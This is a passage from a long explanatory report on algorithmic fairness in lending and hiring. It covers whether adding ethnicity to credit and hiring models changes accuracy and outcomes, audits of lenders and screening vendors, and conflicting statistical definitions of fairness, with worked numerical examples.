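| 2 | 8% | 10% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 12% | 14% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 20% | 22% | 20.2% |

The model without ethnicity is nearly right for group A, but its predictions are 1.8 points too low for everyone in group B. Adding ethnicity makes all eight figures right but raises the AUC only from 0.6634 to 0.6657.

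The gain is small because both models put the four bands in the same order. They differ only on pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter from the same band but different groups, which make up fewer than 5% of all pairs. The blind model gives both borrowers the same risk, which counts as half right in the AUC. The aware model ranks the borrower from group B as riskier and is right about 55% of the time. If group B had only 200 of the 10,000 borrowers, the AUC would rise by 0.0005, close to the gain from race in the mortgage study.

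The change matters much more to borrowers in group B. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 13%, the blind model approves three of the four bands in both groups. The aware model also refuses group B's third band, so the group's approval rate falls from 75% to 50%. If the lender wants to earn 5% on one-year loans and recovers nothing from defaults, a borrower in group B's second band pays about 14.4% interest under the blind model and 16.7% under the aware one.

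Most measures of overall accuracy have the same weakness. The average squared error in this example falls only from 0.0960 to 0.0959. A lender would find the problem by checking calibration within each group. The blind model predicts that 11.2% of group B will default, but 13% do.

This also limits what Fuster and colleagues can conclude from their split between flexibility and race, because they measured it by overall accuracy. Race could add very little to a mortgage model's accuracy and still account for a larger part of the change in Black borrowers' predicted risks.

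### Lower returns on loans to Black borrowers

Coots and colleagues found a shift of this kind in their audit of the online lending platform. They first compared how profitable loans to different groups were, a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender prices every loan accurately for its risk, the groups' loans should be about equally profitable. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably overcharged that group relative to its risk.

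The researchers pooled the payments on each group's loans and measured profit by the annual internal rate of return, which accounts for both the size and timing of repayments. A lender that lends $100 and gets back $108 a year later earns 8%. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%, but loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

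| Group | Share who defaulted | Average annual percentage rate (APR) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% |

Black borrowers paid more than white borrowers on average, but not enough to cover the higher losses on their loans. They paid slightly less than Hispanic borrowers, who defaulted less often. Coots and colleagues define discrimination in pricing as a gap that creditworthiness doesn't explain, so by their test the platform favoured Black borrowers and men.

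Default rates alone could not have shown this. Suppose a lender estimates every borrower's risk of default perfectly and approves everyone below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 3% and most in another have 8%, the second group will default more often, even though the lender applied the same standard to both. Comparing returns largely avoids this problem because the interest rate should reflect the difference in risk.

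Deliberate pricing for risk does not easily explain the low returns on loans to Black borrowers. The platform wanted higher returns on riskier loans, so it might have accepted lower returns from a safer group, but its target returns for Black borrowers were among the highest, as were the losses on their loans.

Shopping around could also have explained the gap in returns between Black borrowers and others. If Black borrowers turned down bad offers more often, the loans they accepted would be relatively cheap. The researchers tested this with 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what each approved loan would have earned if every applicant had accepted the first offer, and the gap remained. This is weaker evidence than the actual returns, because the researchers had to predict profits on loans that many applicants never took.

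### What the aware model would change

The researchers then checked for errors in predicted risk by training a blind model on the same features, since the platform withheld its own risk score. The model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but Black borrowers defaulted noticeably more often than it predicted. It also slightly overestimated women's risk of default.

The same pattern appears in the platform's actual prices, so the reconstruction is less likely to have caused the error. Among people who paid the same APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. If the platform's score had been calibrated within each group, people with the same APR should have defaulted at similar rates.

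Next, they gave the model the estimated probability that each borrower belonged to each ethnic group, along with an estimate of sex based on first names. The AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667. The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely (0.662 to 0.669 for the blind model and 0.662 to 0.671 for the aware one). On AUC alone, the two models would probably look interchangeable.

However, the model that included ethnicity was calibrated for every group. If the platform had used it, the approval rate for Black applicants would have fallen by about three percentage points, while the rates for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants would each have risen by about one. The average APR for Black borrowers would have risen by 0.8 percentage points, and the averages for the other ethnic groups would hardly have changed. A three-year loan of $8,668, the average for Black borrowers, would have cost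 about $3.50 more a month, or roughly $130 in total.

The platform would have gained much less, because Black borrowers received just under 10% of the money lent. If the returns on their loans had risen from 7.7% to about 8.5%, the return on the whole portfolio would have increased by less than 0.1 percentage points, even if none of these borrowers had gone to another lender.

Adding a protected attribute can raise or lower a group's approval rate, depending on how well the group repays compared with other people who have the same features. Women in this study repaid better than the blind model predicted, so the aware model would have approved about 1.5 percentage points more of them. In the European car loans that Andreeva and Matuszyk studied, women were also the better risk and lost approvals when the model ignored sex. A ban on using a protected attribute therefore doesn't necessarily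 help the group people expect it to help.

Coots and colleagues don't know why Black borrowers defaulted more often than the platform's model predicted. One possibility they mention is that borrowers with the same income and debts differ in how much help they can get from family and friends after losing a job. The error doesn't mean the platform built its model carelessly, since it may have had no lawful feature that captured the difference. Adding ethnicity to the model would correct the average error, but the platform would also charge a Black borrower with wealthy relatives for a disadvantage she doesn't have.

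### How far the audit can be trusted

The audit covers one lender, and its AUC is much lower than those in the mortgage study. Ethnicity may add less to a model with better information about each borrower. Still, the researchers cite similar errors elsewhere. Business credit scores have underestimated the risk of late payment by minority owners, and a study that linked consumer credit scores to census records found that the scores underestimate Black borrowers' risk.

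The platform's ethnicity data are also imperfect. They come from BISG, which gave no estimate for 14.6% of borrowers. Random errors in BISG would make the groups look more alike, so the true gaps could be larger than the measured ones. But BISG identifies Black people more reliably in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are poorer and their residents default more often than other Black borrowers, the audit would overstate the gap for Black borrowers as a whole. Some of the aware model's small gain may also come from information about where people live.

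The aware model included sex as well as ethnicity, and the study doesn't report how much each contributed to the AUC. The changes in approvals and prices by ethnic group probably come mostly from ethnicity, since men and women make up similar shares of most ethnic groups.

The researchers don't discuss the timing of the loans. Three-year loans from 2019 ran through the pandemic, which the platform could not have predicted when it set its prices. If the resulting loss of income hit Black borrowers harder than other people with similar credit records, some of the gap in returns reflects that unusual shock. A model that included ethnicity and was trained on these loans would then overestimate Black borrowers' risk in normal years. Repeating the audit on loans from other years would show whether the error persists.

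Comparing a lender's returns across groups can reveal unfair pricing but not unfair refusals, because only people who got a loan have a repayment record. If a lender turned away half of its qualified Black applicants at random and priced the other half's loans accurately, its returns would still look the same for every group.

### Predicting approval instead of default

In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) also compared models with and without race, using mortgage applications from 2021. Most of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing over the CFPB's new rule. The models predicted whether the lender approved or denied the application, because the public mortgage data don't record later repayment.

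They tested five types of model. When the models did not use race, sex or the minority share of the local population, the random forest was the most accurate, correctly classifying a median of just over 67% of applications. Adding race made almost no difference to three of the models, including logistic regression, and slightly improved the random forest. The effect on a single decision tree varied widely from test to test, as expected, since small changes in the data can produce a very different tree.

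The researchers then imagined a single lender with $1 billion that funds the safest-looking applications until the money runs out. They compared the expected value of its loans with the share of Black applicants it refused. Including race often lowered that share, notably in the random forest, the single tree and a simple probability model called naive Bayes. This appears to contradict the audit of the online platform, where including ethnicity would have reduced approvals of Black applicants.

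The two results are not comparable, because a model of lenders' decisions predicts what lenders did, whether or not they were right. Suppose lenders in 2021 refused some Black applicants who would have repaid. A model that used race to predict those refusals would become more accurate by copying the lenders' mistake. Samad and colleagues assume that every approved loan is repaid and that every refused applicant would have defaulted. They present this as a simplification, but it rules out the mistaken refusals that a fair-lending study most needs to find. Their results show that the effect of including race varies with the type of model, but don't measure how much race adds to the accuracy of default predictions.

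### Better data as the alternative

Some economists think the larger problem is that lenders know too little about many minority applicants. Suppose half the people in each of two groups have a 4% risk of default and the other half have a 16% risk. In group A, every credit file has enough information to tell which risk applies. In group B, half the files are too short to tell, so the model gives those people the average risk of 10%. A lender that refuses everyone above 8% will approve 50% of group A but only 25% of group B, although both groups have the same actual risk.

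Adding ethnicity to this model would change nothing, because its predictions for group B are already right on average. Knowing that an applicant belongs to group B doesn't show whether her risk is 4% or 16%, though a record of her rent payments might.

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) that widely used American credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because those groups' credit files contain limited information. The way the scores used that information mattered less, as did the rule that keeps protected attributes out of them. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in mortgage approval rates and lending mistakes by about half.

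That would benefit minority applicants far more than adding ethnicity does in any of the other studies. But the estimate comes from a model of the market, and it doesn't show that lenders could collect the missing information at a reasonable cost. People who have never borrowed may have little relevant history to collect. For others, the information already exists. For example, American credit files leave out loans that recent immigrants took out abroad.

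Imprecise predictions are a different problem from the one on the online platform, where the blind model underestimated Black borrowers' average risk of default. Better data could correct that error too, if the lender found what explains the extra defaults. Loans would not necessarily become cheaper for Black borrowers as a group, since accurate information would raise their average predicted risk just as the aware model did. Unlike the aware model, though, better data would raise the price only for the borrowers who really are riskier. Coots and colleagues consider this approach but point out that nobody knows which features would close the gap or how feasible collecting them would be. If the cause is help from relatives, a lender would have to ask about the family's savings, which many applicants would find intrusive and which would also be strongly correlated with ethnicity.

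Lenders may also be able to learn more from the data they already have. In *Credit Scores: Performance and Equity* (2024), Stefania Albanesi and Domonkos Vamossy compared a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model of default. They found that the credit score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate than the score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor-quality data better, and these groups ranked higher as a result.

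This result is more hopeful than that of the mortgage study, in which Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from machine learning. At least two differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Fuster and colleagues looked only at people who got mortgages in the years after the financial crisis, when lenders were strict, so few of them would have had very short or poor credit records. They also gave the same features to the old and new models, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy compared their model with a commercial score. Machine learning may help minority borrowers most where the existing score is least accurate, and much less where lenders have already turned away the people whom that score misjudges.

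## What adding ethnicity does to a hiring model

Most hiring models learn from supervisors' ratings or earlier hiring decisions, which are less objective than a record of loan repayments. Adding ethnicity can therefore help a model predict what managers will think of people without helping it predict how well those people will do the job.

### When the target is someone's opinion

Label bias is a systematic error in the labels, which are the recorded outcomes of past cases that a model learns to predict. Suppose a call-centre company employs 1,600 people from group A and 400 from group B, and 60% of each group do the job well. Supervisors rate 60% of group A as good, but they are harsher on group B and rate only 50% as good. If nothing else in the data predicts ratings, a blind model gives everyone a 58% chance of a good rating, while an aware model gives group A 60% and group B 50%.

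The aware model matches the ratings exactly in both groups, so it would pass the calibration check that exposed the error in the online lender's predictions. But its estimates of who will do the job well are ten points too low for group B, while the blind model's are only two points too low for everyone. The company could not discover this from its records, which contain the ratings but not the quality of the work.

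Past hiring decisions are an even poorer measure of how well people do the job. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes an Amazon tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in captain of a women's crew team. It also cites an audit of another screening model, which found that the two strongest points in an applicant's favour were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. Both could predict whom a company used to hire, but neither would plausibly make someone better at the job.

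### Applicants whose work nobody saw

Like lenders, employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, and this gap in the data is often larger in hiring. The company that Li and colleagues studied rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

Training on past hires can lead a model that uses ethnicity to overestimate or underestimate applicants from a group. Suppose recruiters are prejudiced against group B and accept its members only with an outstanding reference, which the company does not store as data. Those hired will do better than most group B applicants with the same recorded qualifications would. A model trained on these employees would give group B membership a positive weight and overestimate the group's other applicants. If recruiters instead applied a lower standard to group B, the weight would probably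 be negative, and the model would underestimate members of group B who could have met the usual standard.

Some vendors avoid the gap in the data by training a model to predict the recruiter's decision, which is known for every applicant. Others predict hiring but count everyone the recruiter rejected as a failure. Li and colleagues use neither method because both treat the recruiter's judgement as a measure of the applicant's quality. They cite work by Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth showing that such models tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

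### The regression test for employment tests

Psychologists were studying how ethnicity relates to predictions of job performance long before employers used machine learning. Their standard method, which Anne Cleary introduced in 1968 with data from three colleges, fits this equation to people whose test scores and later performance are both known:

performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

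"Group" is 1 for members of the minority and 0 for everyone else. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. If only b₂ differs from zero, the groups' regression lines are parallel but at different heights. If b₃ differs from zero, the lines have different slopes, and the gap between them depends on the score.

Suppose the equation that predicts an applicant's job rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 40 + 0.4 × score − 2 × group, where group is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants. A white applicant who scores 70 has a predicted rating of 68, and a Black applicant with the same score has a predicted rating of 66. An employer that fits one line to both groups will predict something in between, probably close to 68 if most of its employees are white. In that case, it will over-predict the Black applicant's rating by almost two points.

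Most studies have found this pattern, and they usually conclude that a common regression line over-predicts the performance of Black workers, so by the profession's definition the tests are not biased against them. The method also suits machine-learned scores, because a good model's predictions should rise in proportion to performance within each group even if its formula is complicated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) apply it to such scores in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*.

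The differences are small, and the tests predict ratings only weakly. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, part of a 1989 report, examined the General Aptitude Test Battery, which US public employment offices used to refer people to jobs. A committee analysed 72 studies with 6,290 Black and 11,923 non-minority employees. The average correlation between test scores and performance, which in most studies meant supervisors' ratings, was 0.19 for non-minority employees and 0.12 for Black employees. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for less than 4% of the variation in ratings among non-minority employees and less than 1.5% among Black employees.

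The slopes differed significantly in only two of the 72 studies, fewer than chance would usually produce at the 5% level. But most of the studies were too small to detect a modest difference. The slope was steeper for non-minority employees in 47 studies and for Black employees in 25. The National Academies concluded that a common equation was somewhat more likely to over-predict Black workers' performance than to under-predict it. The over-prediction was slight at low scores and somewhat larger at high ones.

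### How large is the error for Hispanic workers?

The evidence on Hispanic workers is less settled. In 2020 the psychologist Christopher Berry and his colleagues estimated that cognitive tests under-predict Hispanic workers' performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. In *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021), Berry and two co-authors instead found that the tests over-predict performance by 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on how they corrected the data. If ratings have a standard deviation of ten points, that is 0.4 to 2 points.

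The result can change sign because it is a difference between two small numbers:

over-prediction = gap in ratings − (correlation × gap in test scores)

The 2021 study found a gap in test scores of 0.76 standard deviations. If the correlation between scores and ratings is 0.2, the scores predict a gap in ratings of 0.15 standard deviations. If the actual gap in ratings is 0.25, the test over-predicts Hispanic performance by 0.10. The 2020 study used a gap in scores of 0.83. With that gap and a correlation of 0.4, the predicted gap in ratings is 0.33, so the test under-predicts Hispanic performance by 0.08 if the actual gap is still 0.25.

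Employees' test scores usually vary less than applicants' do, because the employer has turned away many low scorers. This weakens the correlation, so researchers have a reason to adjust it upward. However, about 83% of the 119 studies behind the 2021 result tested existing employees, often without recording how the employer had chosen them. Aguinis and Culpepper recount the resulting dispute in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*. Critics of the 2021 study say that employers almost never hire at random, so some correction is necessary. Its defenders reply that the data needed to calculate it usually don't exist. The 2020 study drew its correlation and its two gaps from different sets of studies, whereas the 2021 study took all three from the same workers, which makes its answer more credible.

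### Biased ratings or flawed statistics

Two explanations of over-prediction would undermine the usual conclusion that the tests treat minorities fairly. Supervisors may rate Black and Hispanic workers too low, or the regression may show a difference that isn't there.

If a supervisor rates every Black worker two points too low, the resulting equation is the same as if Black workers really performed two points worse. The best way to distinguish the two is to measure performance without relying on supervisors' ratings. *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* did this for 972 employees of a clothing manufacturer who had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery. On objective measures, test scores predicted performance better for Black employees than for white employees, and a common cut-off under-predicted the performance of Black applicants. This is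 what one would expect if biased ratings explained the usual finding. But the result comes from a single company, and sewing may not resemble jobs in which performance is harder to count.

Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce make the statistical objection in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*. They simulated more than three million combinations of sample size, test quality and real group differences. The standard procedure for detecting test bias often missed differences in slope between groups, and often indicated that a test over-predicted minority performance when it did not.

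Measurement error is one source of such false results. Suppose ability affects performance in the same way for everyone, and average ability is 60 in group A and 50 in group B. Test scores reflect both ability and luck, with ability accounting for 80% of the variation within each group. Someone who scores 55 has an expected ability of 56 if she is in group A, because a score below her group's average is partly bad luck. In group B, 55 is above average and partly good luck, so her expected ability is 54. The regression will show a difference in performance between the groups at the same score, even though ethnicity has no effect on performance.

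This objection matters less to someone building a predictive model than to someone judging the test, because the employer has only the imperfect score, and knowing the applicant's group as well improves the prediction. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, avoided the disputed procedure and calculated the over-prediction from earlier estimates of the correlations and group gaps, corrected for known statistical distortions. They still found that cognitive tests typically over-predicted Black workers' performance, in both simple and complex jobs. *On the assessment of predictive bias in selection systems* (2021), a study funded by the College Board, which runs the SAT, also found that the familiar pattern by ethnicity holds widely. None of these corrections can remove a consistent bias in supervisors' ratings, so such bias remains a possible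 explanation.

The four-term equation is an aware model. Using it to hire would lower the predicted ratings of Black and probably Hispanic applicants relative to white applicants with the same score, much as the aware credit model raised Black borrowers' predicted risk. In the earlier example, where both applicants scored 70, a cut-off of 67 on the predicted rating would accept the white applicant and reject the Black applicant.

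Adding ethnicity would improve the model's accuracy very little. Suppose a fifth of a company's workers are Hispanic, and a test that has a correlation of 0.19 with job ratings over-predicts Hispanic workers' ratings by 0.20 standard deviations, the top of the estimated range. Adding ethnicity would raise the correlation from 0.19 to about 0.21, and the share of the variation in ratings that the model accounts for from 3.6% to at most 4.3%. If the over-prediction comes from biased ratings, the model would improve only by predicting that bias more accurately.

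### Hiring as exploration

Résumé data contain many more features than a test score. Li and colleagues obtained 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019. The data include each applicant's education, work history, gender and self-reported ethnicity. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of those hired.

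The economists trained a supervised model, which learns from past cases with known outcomes, on the 2,617 people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The model predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, with an AUC of only 0.64. They then applied it to 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019, using it to select as many people each month as the company's recruiters had. After every 100 applications, they added new outcomes to its data and retrained it.

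They compared this with an "upper confidence bound" algorithm, which deliberately tries unfamiliar candidates. It uses the same kind of prediction but adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is greatest for applicants whose features are far from the training-data average, especially features that vary little in that data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12%, with an uncertainty of two percentage points, and another has 10%, with an uncertainty of five. The supervised model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring algorithm scores them at about 16% and 20% and selects the second, because her interview will provide more information about similar future applicants.

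| Selected by | Asian | White | Black or Hispanic | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (All applicants) | 58% | 29% | 13% | – |
| Recruiters | 57% | 34% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 56% | 40% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 43% | 33% | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploring algorithm without ethnicity or gender | 63% | 23% | 14% | slightly under 27% |

Both algorithms chose people who were about three times as likely to be hired as those the recruiters chose. The supervised model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it. The exploring algorithm had a lower hiring rate because exploring to learn reduces the rate in the short term. The two algorithms' rates were almost the same by the end of the period, and the estimates were too noisy to show a clear difference at any point.

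The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues inferred these people's outcomes from those of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. That works only if recruiters weren't using information missing from the data to pick better candidates. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. If recruiters were using such information, the strict ones should have chosen stronger people, but their interviewees did no better.

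A further test covered borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. About 8.5% of those with high scores from either algorithm were hired, against 6.3% of those with low scores from the exploring algorithm and 5.6% of those with low scores from the supervised model. High scorers were therefore hired more often, as expected, but the differences are small compared with their margins of error. The finding that the hiring rate triples thus depends heavily on the first method. A company with a fixed number of vacancies couldn't hire three times as many people, so it would gain mainly by holding fewer interviews.

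Label bias affects the whole comparison. The company's interviewers graded candidates partly on "cultural fit", and the algorithms were trained to predict whom the interviewers would like. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are testing whether algorithms can improve decisions by the company's own standards. They had performance ratings for only 180 hired people and promotion records for 233. In this small group, top ratings were less likely for the people recruiters had been most likely to interview, but not for those who scored highly on either algorithm.

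### What happened when the algorithm lost ethnicity

Li and colleagues also ran the exploring algorithm without ethnicity or gender. The combined Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the hiring rate fell slightly. The Asian share changed the most, rising from 43% to 63%.

Most applicants were Asian, so when the algorithm could use ethnicity, being Asian made an applicant less unusual and earned them a smaller bonus. Without that information, many Asian applicants looked distinctive because of their education and work history. With ethnicity, the algorithm also gave Asian applicants less credit than others for attending a highly ranked university. Without it, the algorithm had to give everyone the same credit, which favoured Asian applicants.

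The small fall in the hiring rate does not measure how much ethnicity adds to accuracy, because removing ethnicity had two effects that partly cancel out. The blind version had less information for its predictions, but it also explored more among Asian applicants, whom the company hired at a relatively high rate. The supervised model's 4.2% does not show the effect of adding ethnicity either, because it compares an aware model with human recruiters, not with a blind model. The fall from the recruiters' figure could come from ethnicity, from other features that the model weighted differently, or from both.

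The results show that using ethnicity can help a minority in one algorithm and might hurt it in another, depending on how the algorithm uses it. The exploring algorithm's bonus does not explicitly favor any group, but Li and colleagues found that it can put one at a disadvantage. In a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger, the algorithm responded sooner than the supervised model and soon selected Black applicants almost exclusively. When they simulated a decline in minority applicants' quality, it sharply reduced the number it selected. In the real data, the Black and Hispanic share did not trend downward over 16 months.

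Li and colleagues also gave the supervised model quotas that matched the mix of applicants in each batch of 100. Its hiring rate fell to about 10%. The extra Black and Hispanic interviewees cannot account for most of that fall. They made up only about 14% of the people selected, so the rate should have stayed near 27% even if the company had hired none of them. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to timing, because a quota for every batch forces the model to take candidates from each group even when few good ones have applied, and to pass over good ones when many have.

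### Language models that read names

A language model that reads an entire résumé usually sees the applicant's name, and BISG shows how much a surname can reveal about ethnicity. Even without an explicit race feature, the model can treat two applicants with identical careers differently because one is named Jamal and the other Greg.

Auditors test for ethnic bias by changing only the name on a résumé. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to a 2004 experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with matched fictitious applications that carried typically white or Black names. It also cites a 2024 audit by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, who found that résumé screening with language models reproduced many of the race and gender disparities of older hiring software.

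*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that checks every decision. The auditor scores the original application, replaces the protected features with those of the favoured group, and scores it again. If the cut-off is 70 and a résumé gets 68 points with one name and 71 with the other, the name has changed the outcome and the auditor flags the case for review. Flagged cases go into a list, with the largest score changes first.

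Swapping names measures only the direct effect of the name. It misses what the model infers from a historically Black college, membership of a cultural association or a second language, unless the auditor changes those too. A model that receives no names or other protected features always passes this test, even if it selects one group far less often, because there is nothing to swap. The 2026 procedure therefore also reports each group's selection rate.

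### Four million applications to one vendor

The largest study of deployed hiring software, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), examined a blind system of this kind. It draws on 4,197,168 applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose models screen people by how they play online games. The games measure traits such as planning, processing speed and willingness to take risks. The models used no names or résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove group differences while building each model. The applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, before employers began using language models widely.

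For each job, pymetrics asked at least 50 current employees to play the games and trained a model to tell them apart from random players in its database. The model therefore learned to pick out people who resembled those the employer had already hired. If the employer had favoured one ethnic group in the past, the model could give higher scores for a style of play more common in that group, whether or not it helped with the job.

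About 40% of applicants reported their race. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applications and 52.5% of Black ones, a ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. But pooling the jobs hid larger gaps within some of them. Suppose one job accepts 80% of both groups, and another accepts 40% of white and 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If 50% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants apply to the first job and the rest apply to the second, both groups have an overall acceptance rate of 60%.

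Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 and a gap that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. For Hispanic applicants, fewer than 1% of positions showed such a gap. If Black applicants had passed at the same rate as the most successful group in the positions with a gap for Black applicants, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. The true totals may be higher because many applicants did not report their race. New York City's guidance on bias audits of hiring software does not require separate results for each position, so an audit there could miss such gaps.

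The study didn't measure how people performed after being hired, so it can't show whether the gaps reflect real differences in suitability, bias in how employees were chosen for the training data, or differences in playing style that have little to do with the work. It also can't show whether adding ethnicity would make the predictions better or worse.

A biased target can do more damage when many employers buy from one vendor, a concern that also arises in *Mobley v. Workday*. Of the people who applied for ten pymetrics jobs, 4% were turned down for all of them, more than if each decision had been independent. Different employers shared 42 of the models, and applicants normally couldn't replay the games for 330 days, so their applications during that time relied on the same results. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 models and found that at least 52 models recommended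 each person. But an applicant choosing among realistic jobs would need to apply for 25 to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

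## Fairness criteria that conflict

The blind model in the audit of the online lending platform treated applicants alike if they differed only in ethnicity, but it underestimated risk for one ethnic group, Black borrowers, and no other. Whether that is fair depends on the definition of fairness. Statisticians and computer scientists have written several exact definitions, and in 2016 and 2017 they proved that a lender usually can't satisfy all of them at once, whether or not its model uses ethnicity.

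### Five criteria in words and symbols

G is an applicant's ethnic group, A or B, and x is everything else the lender knows about her. Y is 1 if she would repay the loan and 0 if she would default. D is 1 if the lender approves her and 0 if it refuses. S is the model's predicted risk of default, and r(x, G) is her true risk, meaning the share of people with the same features and ethnicity who would default. P is probability.

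| Criterion | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Applicants who differ only in ethnicity get the same decision | D(x, A) = D(x, B) for every x |
| Demographic parity | The lender approves the same share of each group | P(D = 1 given A) = P(D = 1 given B) |
| Equal error rates | People who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, and so do people who would default | P(D = 1 given Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 given Y = 1, B), and the same for Y = 0 |
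| Calibration within groups | In each group, a share s of the people with a predicted risk of s default | P(Y = 0 given S = s, A) = P(Y = 0 given S = s, B) = s |
| Single cut-off on true risk | The lender approves everyone below one level of risk, whatever their group | D = 1 exactly when r(x, G) < t |

Blindness, which means leaving ethnicity out of a model's inputs, is similar to the ban on disparate treatment. But the ban also covers proxies chosen deliberately to stand in for ethnicity, and a blind rule can still use those. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of the literacy tests that kept many African Americans from voting until the 1960s.

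Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, resembles the first step of a disparate-impact claim, in which a court compares those rates. But the law allows small gaps and lets an employer justify large ones.

Equal error rates reflect another idea behind disparate impact, that a neutral rule should not exclude qualified members of a group. But this criterion defines a qualified applicant by what she would later do, while a lender has to justify its decision by what it knew at the time. Lenders also have to estimate error rates, because the applicants they refuse have no repayment record.

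Calibration corresponds roughly to a lender's defense in a disparate-impact case, which is that its score measures creditworthiness and means the same thing for everyone. Psychologists look for much the same property when they check employment tests for predictive bias. But a lender can still discriminate with a calibrated score. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and therefore scores people only by ZIP code. Suppose that in a mostly Black district, half the applicants of each ethnicity have a 4% risk of default and the other half 20%. The bank gives everyone there a score of 12%, which is correct on average for each ethnicity, and refuses anyone above 10%. Its score is calibrated, but it has refused every applicant with a 4% risk, and a court could still find that it deliberately used ZIP code as a proxy for ethnicity.

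Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer the fifth criterion, which *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) defines as "single-threshold fairness". Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default. On average it gains from any applicant whose default risk is below 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 9,000), or 10%. If it refuses members of group B at 8% risk, it gives up profit to exclude them. If it applies the 10% cut-off to everyone, its decisions depend only on repayment, the justification that courts have accepted in lending cases.

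The resemblance to the law fails when true risk depends on ethnicity. A single cut-off could then accept one applicant and reject another who differs only in ethnicity. That is disparate treatment even if the difference in risk is real, as it was in *Manhart*.

### Deriving the conflict

A dispute about criminal justice led to the proofs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with high-risk ratings reoffended at similar rates.

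Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that there was no contradiction. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the rates differ this much, a score that satisfies Northpointe's test must have unequal error rates.

The same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 90% of group A and 80% of group B would repay. In each group, the lender approves 90% of the applicants who would repay, and 95% of all the people it approves repay.

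| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, approved | 810 | 720 |
| All approved applicants | 853 | 758 |
| Approved applicants who default | 43 | 38 |
| All applicants who would default | 100 | 200 |
| Share of would-be defaulters approved | 43% | 19% |

The lender approves applicants who would repay at the same rate in both groups, and its loans to both groups are equally likely to be repaid. But among applicants who would default, those from group A are more than twice as likely to get a loan as those from group B.

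To see why this has to happen, let p be the share of a group that would repay, a the share of those people whom the lender approves, and v the share of approved borrowers who repay. The lender approves p × a good applicants for every applicant in the group. For each good applicant it approves, it also approves (1 − v) ÷ v bad ones, which here is 5 ÷ 95. Dividing the number of bad approvals by the share of bad applicants, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's formula in lending terms:

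share of would-be defaulters approved = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × a

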